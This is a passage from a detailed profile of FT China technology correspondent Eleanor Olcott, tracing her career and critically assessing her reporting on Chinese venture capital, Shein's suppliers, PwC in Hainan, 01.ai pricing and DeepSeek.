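# Eleanor Olcott, China technology correspondent of the Financial Times

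## Education, early career and posts at the Financial Times

Eleanor Olcott is the China technology correspondent of the Financial Times, based in Beijing. She joined the paper in 2021 after working as a China policy analyst. She covers Chinese technology companies, their investors, and the officials in Beijing and Washington who regulate what those companies may sell, buy or build.

Yuan Yang covered Chinese technology for the FT before Olcott. The World Economic Forum's undated profile *Yuan Yang* gives Yang's field as "China's technology sector and technology policy". When the FT hired Olcott, the trade news site Talking Biz News listed her topics as "silicon, consumer technology and regulatory-related news", with "silicon" meaning computer chips. Those topics could include phone makers, shopping apps, chip factories and government orders that stop companies from selling their shares.

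### Terms used on the beat

A byline lists a news story's writers. FT bylines often also give the place they reported from, as in "Eleanor Olcott and Wang Xueqiao in Suzhou" on a September 2024 story. Someone who helped without co-writing the story gets an "additional reporting" credit at the end. Cristina Criddle in San Francisco has one on a story about the cost of AI models, which Olcott (2024) wrote from Beijing that October.

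A confidential source is a person whose identity the reporter knows but does not publish. Reporters usually call such a source "a person familiar with the matter". The phrase is deliberately vague, so readers learn that the person had access to the information, but not whether he or she is an employee, an investor or a rival. In November 2024 Olcott cited "three people familiar with the matter" for the news that Alibaba, the Chinese ecommerce group, was approaching AI staff in California. Readers have little more than the number of sources to go on, and three people may have heard the same thing from one colleague. Sometimes the story gives the reason for the anonymity, as in the Suzhou article, where most of the venture capital executives who spoke to the FT had no authority to speak for their investors.

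The export controls relevant to Olcott's beat are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Washington widened them greatly in October 2022. They mainly affect chips from Nvidia, the American company whose best processors most leading AI developers rely on. In November 2024, Olcott pointed out that the rules still let a Chinese company's American subsidiary use restricted chips in a US data centre. In January of that year, the US Department of Commerce had proposed that cloud providers check the identity of customers who train AI models. Access has since become harder. Experts cited in an AFP report of 27 November 2026, carried by the Deccan Chronicle as *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), said that tighter restrictions were cutting the supply of chips in the short term and giving Beijing more reason to speed up its domestic supply.

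Training is the computation that builds an AI model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, usually in a large sum, but pays for inference each time a user asks a question. In October 2024, Olcott reported both costs for a model from the Beijing start-up 01.ai: $3mn for "pre-training", the first stage of training, and 14 cents of inference per million tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write.

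### Cambridge, Taiwan and TS Lombard

Olcott graduated from the University of Cambridge in 2017 with an academic award, according to *Eleanor Olcott*, her staff page at TS Lombard, the research firm she later joined. Her author page at the online essay magazine Engelsberg Ideas, also titled *Eleanor Olcott*, gives her subject as Chinese politics. Cambridge has no undergraduate degree of that name, so this was probably her focus within a broader course.

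She then went to National Taiwan University in Taipei. TS Lombard describes this as further study, "learning Mandarin", while Engelsberg Ideas calls her a graduate of the university. TS Lombard's description fits the dates better, because Olcott left Cambridge in 2017 and started at TS Lombard in September 2018, which was enough time for a language course but hardly for a second degree.

Olcott specialised in Chinese politics and political economy at TS Lombard, a London firm that sells economic and political research to investors. One of her articles for the firm, "China's green revolution" (8 February 2021), discussed President Xi Jinping's pledge at a UN summit in September 2020 that China would become carbon neutral by 2060. She wrote that the expansion of the country's coal power production towards the end of that year cast doubt on the pledge.

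Olcott seems to have done little journalism before the FT. Talking Biz News wrote that she had "worked at" the BBC, Sky News, the newspaper publisher Trinity Mirror and The Japan Society, and had interned at The Economist. But TS Lombard, her former employer, lists the BBC, The Economist and Sky News together under "work experience", which in Britain normally means a short placement, often unpaid and often taken by students. TS Lombard had no obvious reason to play down her record. Short placements also fit the dates better, since she had only a little over a year between Cambridge and TS Lombard and spent part of it on Mandarin.

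Olcott's job at Trinity Mirror is harder to date because TS Lombard's profile of her omits it. The company changed its name to Reach in 2018, so she most likely worked there as a student or in the months just after. She had also published in The Guardian and the Japan Times by the time TS Lombard wrote the profile. She therefore had some experience of journalism when the FT hired her, but she is very unlikely to have had a long earlier career as a reporter. Her main professional experience was in analysing Chinese policy for investors.

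That background was useful for covering Chinese technology at the time. In November 2020 Beijing had cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company carved out of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed. By 2021 a China technology reporter needed to understand regulators and the Communist party at least as well as gadgets, and the FT included "regulatory-related news" in her job.

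### A year at Tsinghua that is hard to date

Olcott also holds a degree from Schwarzman College, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The programme is a fully funded one-year master's in global affairs. It admits up to 200 people a year, according to Oxford University's announcement of its own graduates' places for 2026–27. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business (CKGSB) says in a speaker profile that Olcott graduated "with academic scholarships" from Cambridge and Schwarzman College. Every Schwarzman student receives a scholarship, so the distinction there is being admitted.

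None of the profiles gives the year. TS Lombard mentions Taipei and leaves out Schwarzman College, which suggests that she went there after September 2018. Beyond that, every academic year has something against it:

- 2018–19 would have begun just as she joined TS Lombard.
- 2019–20 would have required a long leave from the firm.
- 2020–21 would have overlapped with her article on coal.
- 2021–22 would have overlapped with her first year at the FT.

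An overlap is possible, particularly during the pandemic, when many courses moved online. Talking Biz News named only Cambridge when it reported her appointment. That might point to the last of these years, or the notice may just have been short.

It is unclear whether Olcott worked as a journalist in Taiwan before or after she joined the FT. Engelsberg Ideas describes her as "a journalist in Taiwan, writing about politics, technology, and markets" and lists Schwarzman College, so the description dates from after her degree there. She may have been freelancing before the FT hired her. But Talking Biz News gave her most recent job as policy analyst and did not mention reporting from Taiwan, and CKGSB names Taiwan alongside Hong Kong among her bases before Beijing. Both details make it somewhat more likely that she was in Taiwan after she joined the FT. However, a magazine would normally name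 the newspaper a contributor works for, and Engelsberg Ideas does not mention the FT.

### The FT: London, Hong Kong and Beijing

The FT hired Olcott in about August 2021. The hiring notice on Talking Biz News has no visible date, but the site numbers its posts, and this one falls between two by Mariam Ahmed: Ahmed (2021), *Hsien Lin joins FT as a data reporter*, from 5 August, and Ahmed (2021), *Financial Times hires Langley as breaking news reporter*, from 2 September. Its number suggests that the notice appeared in late August, and Olcott may have started some weeks later.

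She was to start in London and then join the paper's Asia team. This was a common arrangement in 2021, when China had all but closed its borders because of Covid-19 and many reporters covered the country from outside. She then worked in Hong Kong, or in both Taiwan and Hong Kong in an order that CKGSB does not make clear. It is also unclear when she moved to Beijing. She had a Beijing byline on 19 October 2024, but she could have moved well before then, and a byline does not prove residence, since she was filing from Shanghai a month later.

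### Did the beat move to AI and chips?

It would be natural to suppose that Olcott began as a general technology reporter and turned to AI and chips in about 2023. The world gave her reason to. The wider export controls came in October 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after, and from then on the question of whether Chinese companies could build competitive AI on restricted hardware was among the biggest in her field. The dated evidence on her own work runs as follows:

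- **August 2021 (approximate):** the FT hires her to cover silicon, consumer technology and regulation.
- **12 September 2024, Suzhou:** with Wang Xueqiao, a long article on the collapse of venture capital in China.
- **19 October 2024, Beijing:** how Chinese AI companies cut the cost of their models.
- **19 November 2024, Shanghai:** Chinese technology groups' recruitment of AI staff in California.
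- **February 2025 or later:** chip stories written with Zijing Wu, whose appointment Roush (2025) reported in *Financial Times hires Wu to cover Asia tech*.

AI and chips clearly take up much of Olcott's later work. Chips were part of her job from the start, under the name of silicon, so covering them was not a change of assignment. She also continued to cover other parts of her brief. The Suzhou article is about start-up finance and the state's treatment of private business, and after 2023 she also wrote about the online fashion retailer Shein and the accounting firm PwC.

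A proper test would compare a count of her stories from 2021 and 2022 with the later ones, and three articles from a single autumn are not enough for that. The most likely explanation is that the scope of her beat stayed the same while the news within it changed. Even the stories from late 2024 that are plainly about AI focus on older concerns of the beat, such as what companies can afford and what governments let them buy.

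The World Economic Forum's *Eleanor Olcott* and CKGSB both describe her as China technology correspondent in Beijing. The forum's page has a 2026 copyright line, but this is weak evidence of a recent update because the same line appears on its outdated profile of Yuan Yang. That profile still calls Yang an FT correspondent in Beijing, although she has been a member of the British parliament since July 2024. A search found no dated FT byline of Olcott's from 2026, but this may mean little, since most of the paper's stories are behind a paywall. Techmeme's headline listing for one of her FT interviews, *An interview with Kai-Fu Lee on his startup 01.ai*, is undated. The stories with Wu show her covering the beat in 2025 at the earliest, and nothing indicates that she has left it.

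## Reporting from site visits and company data

In August and September 2024 Olcott published three stories, reported from a science park in Suzhou, a garment district in Guangzhou and a building site on the island of Hainan. The Suzhou story, about venture capital, is the longest and the one people argued about.

### Venture capital after the boom

On 12 September Olcott and Wang Xueqiao reported that venture capital had all but collapsed in China. Venture capital firms raise money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and buy stakes in young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses on the rest. The reporters began at BioBay, a state-run science park, where the only sound in a five-storey tower for biotech and drug start-ups came from a generator. Scores of tenants had moved out or closed, and dust covered many of the offices. Dealers, whose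 business cards still lay around, had bought up computers and lab equipment to resell in Malaysia or Indonesia. BioBay told the FT that it was "hoping to sublease" the space.

An empty tower is some evidence of the downturn in biotech, where financing in 2023 was 60 per cent below its 2021 peak. For the industry as a whole, the reporters relied on interviews with 11 executives at state-run and private venture capital firms, along with academics, entrepreneurs and other specialists. The interviewees blamed the slow economy, the retreat of American investors and President Xi Jinping's campaigns against technology companies and corruption.

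They also described a change in what happens when a start-up fails. Many Chinese investors buy their shares with a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy the shares back if it has not listed or found a buyer by an agreed date. ECGI's *Redemption rights in Chinese VC deals* gives the usual price as the original investment plus 8 to 15 per cent interest a year. For years few funds enforced these clauses, because their successes more than covered their losses, but by 2024 the funds' own investors wanted their money back. The Chinese business publication Caixin had counted 41 lawsuits since 2023 by Shenzhen Capital Group, the leading state-owned venture firm. Of these, 35 were against companies, most of which had missed a listing deadline and not bought back their shares.

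Two executives at renminbi funds told Olcott and Wang that founders now had to accept personal liability because a promise from the company was no longer enough. "We require our founders to put their house and car on the line," one said. That fund had turned down a profitable, growing company because its founder refused. An executive at a state-run fund described checking founders' bank deposits and property. Founders with US citizenship also had to hand over the company chop, the stamp that authenticates documents in China, so that the fund could take control if they fled.

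Lawyers have since confirmed that such terms are common. In Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), the Chinese firm Zhong Lun wrote that over 90 per cent of deals include redemption rights and that about two thirds of those arrangements make the founder personally liable. An executive quoted by the FT had called personal liability "mandatory", which overstates it for the market as a whole, but not by much. The consequences are harsher than in the US or Europe because China has no national personal bankruptcy law, so a founder who cannot pay may owe the money for life.

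The estimate that state-run funds accounted for about 80 per cent of capital in the market is weaker. Three executives gave it separately, but other measures are much lower. Ji Xing, a partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital, said in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* that state-backed limited partners' share of the money in renminbi funds rose from 20 per cent in 2014 to 41 per cent in 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2026) found investors with state or government ties in nearly 40 per cent of the roughly 250 deals it handled in 2025, including investors in which the state holds only a minority stake. Han Kun counted deals, not money, and its clients may not be typical, so neither figure refutes the estimate. But executives who raise most of their money from local governments probably see more state capital than others. The state's share has clearly grown, but 80 per cent is probably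 too high.

### The fall from 51,302 start-ups to 1,202

The most widely repeated figure came from IT Juzi, a Beijing company that keeps a database of start-ups. It counted 51,302 start-ups founded in China in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, a fall of nearly 98 per cent.

Many readers took this to mean all new companies. Ma (2024), in *China's startup scene is dead as investors pull out*, wrote in Fortune that the number of new companies started in China each year had collapsed. *China estimate and debate of the day* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the two figures as a major sign of "economic malaise" but added that China had begun with far too many start-ups. The FT had invited the misreading by using the phrase "a dramatic fall in new company formation" in its subheading.

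Li Jinxiang, founder of the investment data platform Rhino Data, put the number of new companies in China at about 10 million in 2023, up 48 per cent from 6.8 million in 2018. Some counts are higher because they include very small businesses. Xinhua's *China reports daily average of 26,000 new businesses in 2025* (2026) gives an official total of 25.74 million new businesses for 2025, but a daily average of 26,000 enterprises comes to only about 9.5 million for the year. The rest are presumably sole traders.

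The FT later added a note to the article explaining that the data covered "a selective universe of VC-related start-ups", not every new incorporation, and that the paper had updated the chart to make this clearer. The chart's footnote now defines the group as start-ups with venture backing, plus some unfunded ones in fields that interest venture investors. These changes clarify what IT Juzi was counting, but the count has another problem.

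Wen Feixiang, IT Juzi's founder, called the FT's citation "inaccurate" on social media two days after publication. Xu (2024), in *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year* for the financial news outlet Yicai, reported Wen as saying that IT Juzi chooses which companies to include and has trouble recording new ones promptly. The FT's note now includes the first point but not the second. By September 2024, the database had had about six years to find companies founded in 2018, but less than two to find those founded in 2023. If it takes several years to find most of the companies founded in any one year, its chart will slope down in the most recent years whether or not fewer companies are being founded. The FT marked the 2024 figure as incomplete, but the 2023 figure was probably incomplete too.

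Wen had a motive to downplay the numbers, since a Beijing data company gains little from supplying the main statistic for an article on how China "throttled" its private sector. The point about delay still holds, and an older source supports part of it. Fu (2021), in *No, the Chinese Start-Up World Is Not Collapsing*, checked lists of Chinese companies worth over $1bn and found frequent mismatches between IT Juzi and another respected source. A contact at the investment firm Hillhouse explained that such databases draw on media reports, so they miss unpublicised funding rounds.

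That matters more if start-ups have begun to disclose less, as Li told Xu they had. Investment had moved from consumer internet companies, which want publicity, to manufacturing and energy companies that sell to other businesses. Only 30 per cent of the companies that received private equity investment in 2023 disclosed it publicly. Olcott and Wang had reported the same move into manufacturing, but not its likely effect on the count.

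Olcott answered her critics, but the only available account of her reply is in Abt's *A New Peak of Disinformation*, a hostile blog post that accuses the FT of propaganda. It quotes her as writing on X that IT Juzi was "China's leading data provider on startups" and tracked nearly every field in which a venture capitalist would invest. That is a fair defence of using IT Juzi, and it partly answers the objection from Glenn Luk, an investment specialist, that the list was narrow. But a database with such broad coverage can still be years late in adding new companies.

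Comparing the 1,202 with the number of 2018 start-ups that IT Juzi had found by September 2019 would settle how much of the fall is real, but nobody in the dispute seems to have published the 2019 count. Other measures put the downturn at a very different size. One comes from *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*, in which Groenewegen-Lau used figures from the investment website Crunchbase.

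| Measure | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups founded (IT Juzi) | 2018 to 2023 | −98% | Olcott |
| Companies receiving private equity investment (Rhino Data) | 2018 to 2023 | −36% | Xu |
| Number of fundraisings (Zero2IPO) | first half of 2023 to first half of 2024 | −38% | Xu |
| Venture capital invested (Crunchbase) | 2023 to 2024 | −32% | Groenewegen-Lau |

None of these can directly replace the first row, because investors can keep funding older companies while few people start new ones. But Han Kun's records make a near-total halt in new companies hard to believe. The earliest funding rounds made up 18 per cent of its deals in 2018 and 36 per cent in 2023. If almost nobody had been founding companies, that share should eventually have shrunk.

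The downturn was severe, and the article's account of redemption clauses has held up well. But the fall from 51,302 to 1,202 can't be used to measure how severe it was, even with the FT's note. The Beijing executive who told the reporters that the whole industry had "just died" was also too gloomy. Han Kun handled more deals in 2025 than in 2024, although their average size fell to a nine-year low. AI software and intelligent hardware, including robots, made up 40 per cent of the deals, up from 26 per cent. Suzhou's share rose to nearly 10 per cent, so the city was attracting investors again.

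### Shein's suppliers in Guangzhou

Olcott's column on Shein appeared on 26 August, when the company hoped to list in London. She visited eight factories in Panyu, a suburb of Guangzhou where so many workshops sew for Shein that people call part of it "Shein village". Critics had asked whether $5 dresses meant miserable wages. Olcott concluded that Shein's prices were low despite its labour costs.

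Her evidence was that workers at Shein's suppliers typically earned Rmb7,000 to Rmb12,000 a month ($982 to about $1,680), depending on how many garments they finished, while other blue-collar workers in the area averaged Rmb5,500 to Rmb6,500. She attributed the low prices to other factors. One factory manager used cheaper fabric for Shein than for Taobao, Alibaba's domestic shopping site, because Taobao gave factories more money to cover their costs. Shein also shipped straight from Chinese warehouses to Western shoppers, which avoided middlemen and, for most parcels, import duty. The whole supply chain was in one district, so a factory could get fabric or a repair engineer within half an hour.

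The column compares monthly pay but doesn't give the other workers' hours. One manager described the work at Shein's suppliers as 12 hours a day. Over the same number of days, Rmb7,000 for 12-hour days is equivalent to about Rmb4,700 for eight-hour days, which would be below the local average, while Rmb12,000 is equivalent to Rmb8,000, well above it. The column therefore shows that workers at Shein's suppliers took home more each month, but not that they earned more per hour. It also doesn't make clear whether the wage figures came from managers, workers or payslips.

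The second half of the column is about the workers' age. Several managers said that they struggled to hire skilled workers, and one said that millennials did not want the job. Beijing's solution to the shrinking workforce is automation, but the most advanced machine Olcott saw in the eight factories was "a creaky electronic clothesline", because owners with very thin margins could not afford better. She ended by imagining Panyu always being as quiet as it was during the workers' midday nap.

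Eight factories are enough to show how a district like this works and that some of Shein's suppliers have hardly automated at all, but too few to show how common that is among its thousands of suppliers. Even if Olcott had picked the eight at random, finding no automated factory among them would be consistent with up to three in ten being automated. She almost certainly didn't pick at random, since a reporter sees only the factories that let her in, and those may well treat their workers better than average. This selection is a bigger problem for her evidence on wages than for her evidence on automation, because a manager with modern machines would have had good reason to show them off.

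The column relies on national statistics for Chinese industry as a whole. Average pay in private manufacturing more than doubled in the decade to the end of 2022. A shortage of workers could explain the rise, but so could higher productivity, which allowed factories to pay more. The managers' complaints are some evidence of a shortage, at least in clothing, where even relatively high monthly pay was not attracting young people.

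### PwC's unfinished campus

For the third story, published on 17 September, Olcott went to Haitang Bay, a resort area in the Hainan city of Sanya, where PwC was building a training institute called Reimagine Park. She wrote the article with Stephen Foley in New York and Chan Ho-him in Hong Kong. PwC China had said in 2022 that it would invest more than Rmb1bn (about $140mn) in the project. The plans showed nine buildings linked by futuristic shuttles, with completion due in 2025.

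Olcott photographed the shells of three buildings on the site, their interiors only partly finished. A man building a road past the campus said the workers had left at the end of July. Someone still employed at the nearly deserted site and a person close to PwC both confirmed that construction had stopped a few weeks earlier. Another person said the project was under strategic review. The three institutions PwC had named as partners, including the business school Insead, told the FT they were no longer involved.

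The visit matters much more here than in the other two stories, because the claim was about the site itself and anyone could have gone to Haitang Bay to check it. One quiet day at the site might only mean a holiday or a late delivery, but the witnesses rule that out.

The reporters could not tell from the visit why work had stopped. They reported the halt alongside the collapse of Evergrande, a property developer whose accounts PwC China had approved for years. Chinese authorities found that Evergrande's main mainland unit had inflated its revenues by nearly $80bn, and on 13 September they fined PwC China Rmb441mn and suspended it for six months. If the road builder had the date right, the workers left about six weeks before the penalty, so the penalty itself cannot have been the cause. But PwC China was already losing clients and cutting costs in expectation of it, so Evergrande remains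 the most likely explanation. The road builder also guessed that "it must be to do with Evergrande."

### The 2025 SOPA award

Olcott's entry for the 2025 young journalist award from the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) included all three stories, along with two on Chinese AI companies. The entry's copy of the venture capital article includes the FT's note about the data, so the judges could see the correction.

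Qianer Liu of The Information won SOPA's young journalist award, according to SOPA's *Awards Finalists*. The other finalists were John Yoon of The New York Times and Olcott, who had earlier written about chips with Liu. SOPA gives only one young journalist award across its global, regional and Chinese-language groups, and its judges consider each entry as a whole.

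## Reporting and commentary on Chinese AI companies

In an article from Beijing on 19 October 2024, three months before DeepSeek became widely known, Olcott explained how Chinese developers were building competitive AI models on small budgets. Near the top, she named DeepSeek and 01.ai as start-ups that had cut prices by using smaller data sets and hiring cheap but skilled engineers. Most of the article is about 01.ai, though, and the only person she quoted was its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China.

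### The price of Yi-Lightning

Olcott reported that 01.ai's new model, Yi-Lightning, cost 14 cents per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $4.40, which makes GPT-4o about 31 times as expensive.

The 14 cents is 01.ai's own figure, but customers could check it. TMTPost (2024) reported that Lee announced a price of 0.99 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens at the model's launch that week and said that 01.ai still made a profit on it. TechRadar quoted him as putting the company's inference cost at 10 cents. If both figures are right, 01.ai had about 4 cents per million tokens left to cover its other costs. The 31-fold gap is therefore a difference in price, and some of it may have come from OpenAI's profit margin rather than any Chinese advantage in running models.

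The $4.40 figure also depends on an assumption about the mix of input and output. OpenAI charges less for input, the text a user sends, than for output, the text the model writes. By August 2024 GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *Prices Tumble*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Price comparisons often use three input tokens for every output token, which gives an average of $4.38. Yi-Lightning had a single price for both, so GPT-4o cost 18 times as much for input and 71 times as much for output.

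Lee said he wanted a competitive model, not the best one, that would be "five to 10 times less expensive" for developers, a more modest figure than any of these ratios. In a ranking based on users' votes, 01.ai shared third place among AI companies with Elon Musk's x.AI, behind OpenAI and Google.

The $3mn cost of pre-training Yi-Lightning is Lee's own figure. He also said that his team had only 2,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, but did not specify which kind. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek later used in its accounts, $3mn pays for 2,000 chips for about a month. The figure is plausible for one training run, but it leaves out salaries, data, earlier experiments and any failed runs. TechRadar compared the $3mn with the $80mn to $100mn that OpenAI had spent on GPT-4. The comparison is favourable to 01.ai because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 about two years earlier, when everyone's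 methods were less efficient.

01.ai fell behind the leading developers despite its low pricing. In January 2025 Lee announced that it would stop pre-training the largest models and concentrate on smaller, faster ones (TechNode, 2025). By March he expected DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to be the dominant Chinese developers. When Olcott interviewed him again, on an unknown date, 01.ai was building AI agents for companies.

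The price gap has lasted. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), DeepSeek charged about 28 cents in August 2026 for output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a ratio of 89. The comparable ratio in 2024, for output alone, was 71, so the gap had grown only modestly. DeepSeek charged the same 28 cents for output in 2024, for a much weaker model.

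### Two errors in the October article

Olcott also compared Yi-Lightning with a smaller OpenAI model priced at 26 cents, which she called "GPT o1-mini". OpenAI had no model with that name, but it did have GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering. The prices below come from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) and two DeepLearning.AI articles, *Prices Tumble* and *Reasoning in High Gear*.

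| Model, autumn 2024 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average at three input to one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | $4.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 |
| o1-mini | $3.00 | $12.00 | $5.25 |

The 26 cents is clearly the price of GPT-4o mini. No blend of input and output prices for o1-mini could be that low, since even its input cost $3. OpenAI's *o1-mini* page later listed $1.10 for input and $4.40 for output, which is still far above 26 cents. Olcott's point holds despite the wrong model name, because Yi-Lightning cost a little over half as much as OpenAI's cheap model. But anyone who took the name literally would have thought o1-mini was about 20 times cheaper than it was. The copy of the article in her 2025 SOPA entry still has the wrong name.

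The other error matters more, because it concerns why the models were cheap. Olcott wrote that 01.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Stepfun had adopted a "model-of-expert" approach, which she described as combining many neural networks trained on industry-specific data. She almost certainly meant mixture of experts, which works differently.

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. In an ordinary "dense" model, each token uses all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the higher-scoring experts. The next token may go to different experts. In the DeepSeek model described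 by the consulting firm Bain, each token uses 37bn of 671bn parameters, or about 5.5 per cent. This reduces computation, but the other parameters still take up memory.

The experts are parts of one network and normally train together on the same broad data, while the router learns which of them to use. Engineers do not assign subjects such as medicine or law to particular experts, which often end up specialising more by type of word than by subject. Some researchers have trained separate networks on separate subjects and then merged them, which is closer to Olcott's description, but DeepSeek did not build its 2024 models that way.

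Olcott was right that a mixture of experts can match a dense model with less computing power, and that it is harder to train, often because the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little. But she was wrong to tie the method to data, writing that Chinese companies were competing to develop the best data sets for training their "experts". They may well have been competing over data, as Lee described scanning books and collecting WeChat articles that are not on the open web. But good data helps a dense model too, and a mixture of experts saves computing power by leaving most of the network idle.

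### Hiring in California

A month later, on 19 November, Olcott reported from Shanghai that Alibaba, ByteDance and the food delivery company Meituan were expanding their AI teams in California. She used publicly available evidence and accounts from unnamed sources.

The public evidence that Alibaba was recruiting in the US was a set of LinkedIn adverts for an applied scientist, a machine-learning engineer and a product marketing manager. The adverts did not show whom it was pursuing, but confidential sources said it had approached people who had worked at OpenAI and the biggest American technology companies. Another person told Olcott that the team would work on Accio, an AI search engine for merchants. A former OpenAI researcher described a stream of messages from Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Meituan, that offered jobs and asked about the researcher's time at OpenAI.

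Two people also told her about an email in which an Alibaba recruiter said the company planned to spin off the Californian team as a start-up. Even if the email said exactly that, this is the least reliable claim in the story, because recruiters have a reason to make a job sound like a start-up, particularly to people who might not want to work for a large Chinese company.

The Meituan passage relies almost entirely on confidential sources. Two people said executives had grown alarmed about falling behind in AI. One of them described a new team called GN06, under co-founder Wang Huiwen, which was exploring menu translation and AI companions. Some of its members split their time between Beijing and the San Francisco Bay Area. Wang's role had a second source, the Chinese news site 36Kr, which Olcott credited with first reporting that he ran a new AI unit.

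ByteDance had the most established presence. Multiple people told Olcott that it had researchers in California working on Doubao, its large language model, who reported to Zhu Wenjia, who was mainly in Beijing. She used the LinkedIn profile of Wu Yuxin, a co-founder of Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, to report that he was in San Francisco and had worked at Meta and Google Brain. She relied on his website and confidential sources to report that he was working on models that handle images as well as text. None of the four companies commented.

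This is good evidence that the companies were hiring and of what some of the new staff would do, but much weaker evidence of the scale of hiring. Olcott gave no headcount for any of the new teams, and three adverts and some messages could mean ten people or a hundred. Her only staff figure was for Baidu, which employed several hundred people at its American research centre in 2017 and later cut it back sharply. Without a comparable figure for 2024, it is hard to tell whether Chinese companies were returning to Silicon Valley on a large scale or only replacing part of what Baidu had cut.

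### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

Olcott first wrote about DeepSeek in the summer of 2024, according to the description of *The story behind DeepSeek's breakthrough* (2025), a Financial Times podcast episode on which she was the guest. The most likely candidate for that first story is the newspaper's 9 June article on how High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had developed DeepSeek-V2, a model that cost less than its rivals and ranked among China's best. The article appeared seven months before investors panicked about DeepSeek's low costs and unusual owner. Olcott's October article links to it, but it is usually credited to Ryan McMorrow alone, so she may have contributed to it or written another story that summer.

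The best-known article is *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), which described the company's rise. It was published on 24 January, four days after DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. The following Monday, the stock market lost about $1tn, a fall that The Irish Times' *The global AI race* (2025) attributed to DeepSeek. When the article appeared, before the crash, the shock in its headline was still mostly confined to people who worked in AI.

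Other outlets relied on FT reporting for their accounts of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Fortune (2025) repeated that he began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project while running High-Flyer. Lazarus (2025), in a profile for the same magazine, used a business partner's recollection from the FT that Liang had talked of building something that would change the game, and that his partners had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it. People tend to remember such conversations more vividly after the project succeeds, so the anecdote is weaker evidence than the chip purchases.

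Other evidence supports the reported chip purchases. Liang told 36Kr in 2023 that High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington restricted them, and the fund's second supercomputer cost about Rmb1bn. Firstpost, which also cited the FT on the high salaries of DeepSeek's engineers, gave the well-known figure of $5.6mn as the cost of "developing" DeepSeek's latest model. Like Lee's $3mn, that sum covered the computing time for training but not the earlier research or the purchase of the machines.

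On 31 January Olcott published a profile of Liang under her own name. It followed him from a village in Guangdong province to Zhejiang University, which he entered at 17. Teachers and neighbours in the village remembered a boy who read comic books and excelled at mathematics. These details are vivid, but they explain less about DeepSeek than the hedge fund does.

Olcott discussed DeepSeek on two FT podcasts. In *Tech in 2025*, released on 28 January 2025, the technology news editor Murad Ahmed asked her whether DeepSeek's model showed that China was catching up. Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, provided expert analysis. The 19 February episode covered how Liang had financed DeepSeek when Chinese start-up funding was scarce and often came "with too many strings attached". The published descriptions don't include Olcott's answers, so they don't show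 how far she thought China had caught up.

The February topic follows from her September 2024 article on venture capital. Liang had a profitable hedge fund, so he could spend years on research without promising to buy back investors' shares. DeepSeek had largely avoided the funding market, so its success is poor evidence that the market had recovered.

By 2026 DeepSeek was seeking outside investment after all. In April, Fortune (2026), citing the FT and The Information, reported talks with Tencent and Alibaba that would value the company at $20bn. The FT attributed the move to competition for talent rather than a shortage of cash. In November Bloomberg reported that a fundraising had lifted Liang's fortune to $55bn. It is unclear whether Olcott worked on the FT's April story, and no other major 2026 story about an AI company is clearly hers. Her known work on DeepSeek from 2025 also includes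 reporting on its failed attempt to train a model on Huawei chips.

### Views in her own voice

Very little of Olcott's published work on AI is opinion. The confident claims about China's strengths in the October 2024 article are Lee's, as is the prediction in the later interview that China will beat the US in consumer AI. Headlines are also a poor guide to her views, because editors usually write them.

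One exception is a social media post from January 2025. OpenAI had complained that DeepSeek might have trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Olcott likened the complaint to earlier accusations against OpenAI. She presumably had in mind the authors and publishers who had sued the company for training on their work without permission.

The comparison is fair as a point about consistency, since both disputes are about building a model from material whose owner objects. But the publishers' main legal claim is copyright infringement, while OpenAI relied on its terms of service, which forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. Someone could think OpenAI was right in both disputes or wrong in both. It is unclear from the post whether Olcott believed that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, or whether she thought the practice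 wrong.

A search found no statement by Olcott on AI safety, the risks of advanced AI or how governments should regulate it. Her news stories about export controls and Chinese regulators are not evidence of her views on those subjects.

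## Chip reporting from confidential sources, and its co-authors

Olcott has relied on confidential sources far more for her chip stories than she did in Suzhou or Panyu, mostly for lack of an alternative. Huawei has been on the US trade blacklist since 2019, and any supplier it names in public may be blacklisted too. It isn't listed on a stock market, so no exchange can make it disclose more than it wants to. Its employees and partners rarely say under their own names whether a chip works, because they risk their jobs by talking to reporters, and possibly worse since July 2023, when China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data that bear on national security.

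Outsiders can still check some of what these people say. Satellite images show that a factory exists and roughly when it went up, but not who controls it or what happens inside. Company statements are on the record, but the company chooses what to leave out. Later products are often the best check, because a laboratory can buy a phone, open it and work out how a factory made the chip. A search found no direct public reply from any of the companies to the four stories below, so the main test of those stories is what the companies did and announced afterwards.

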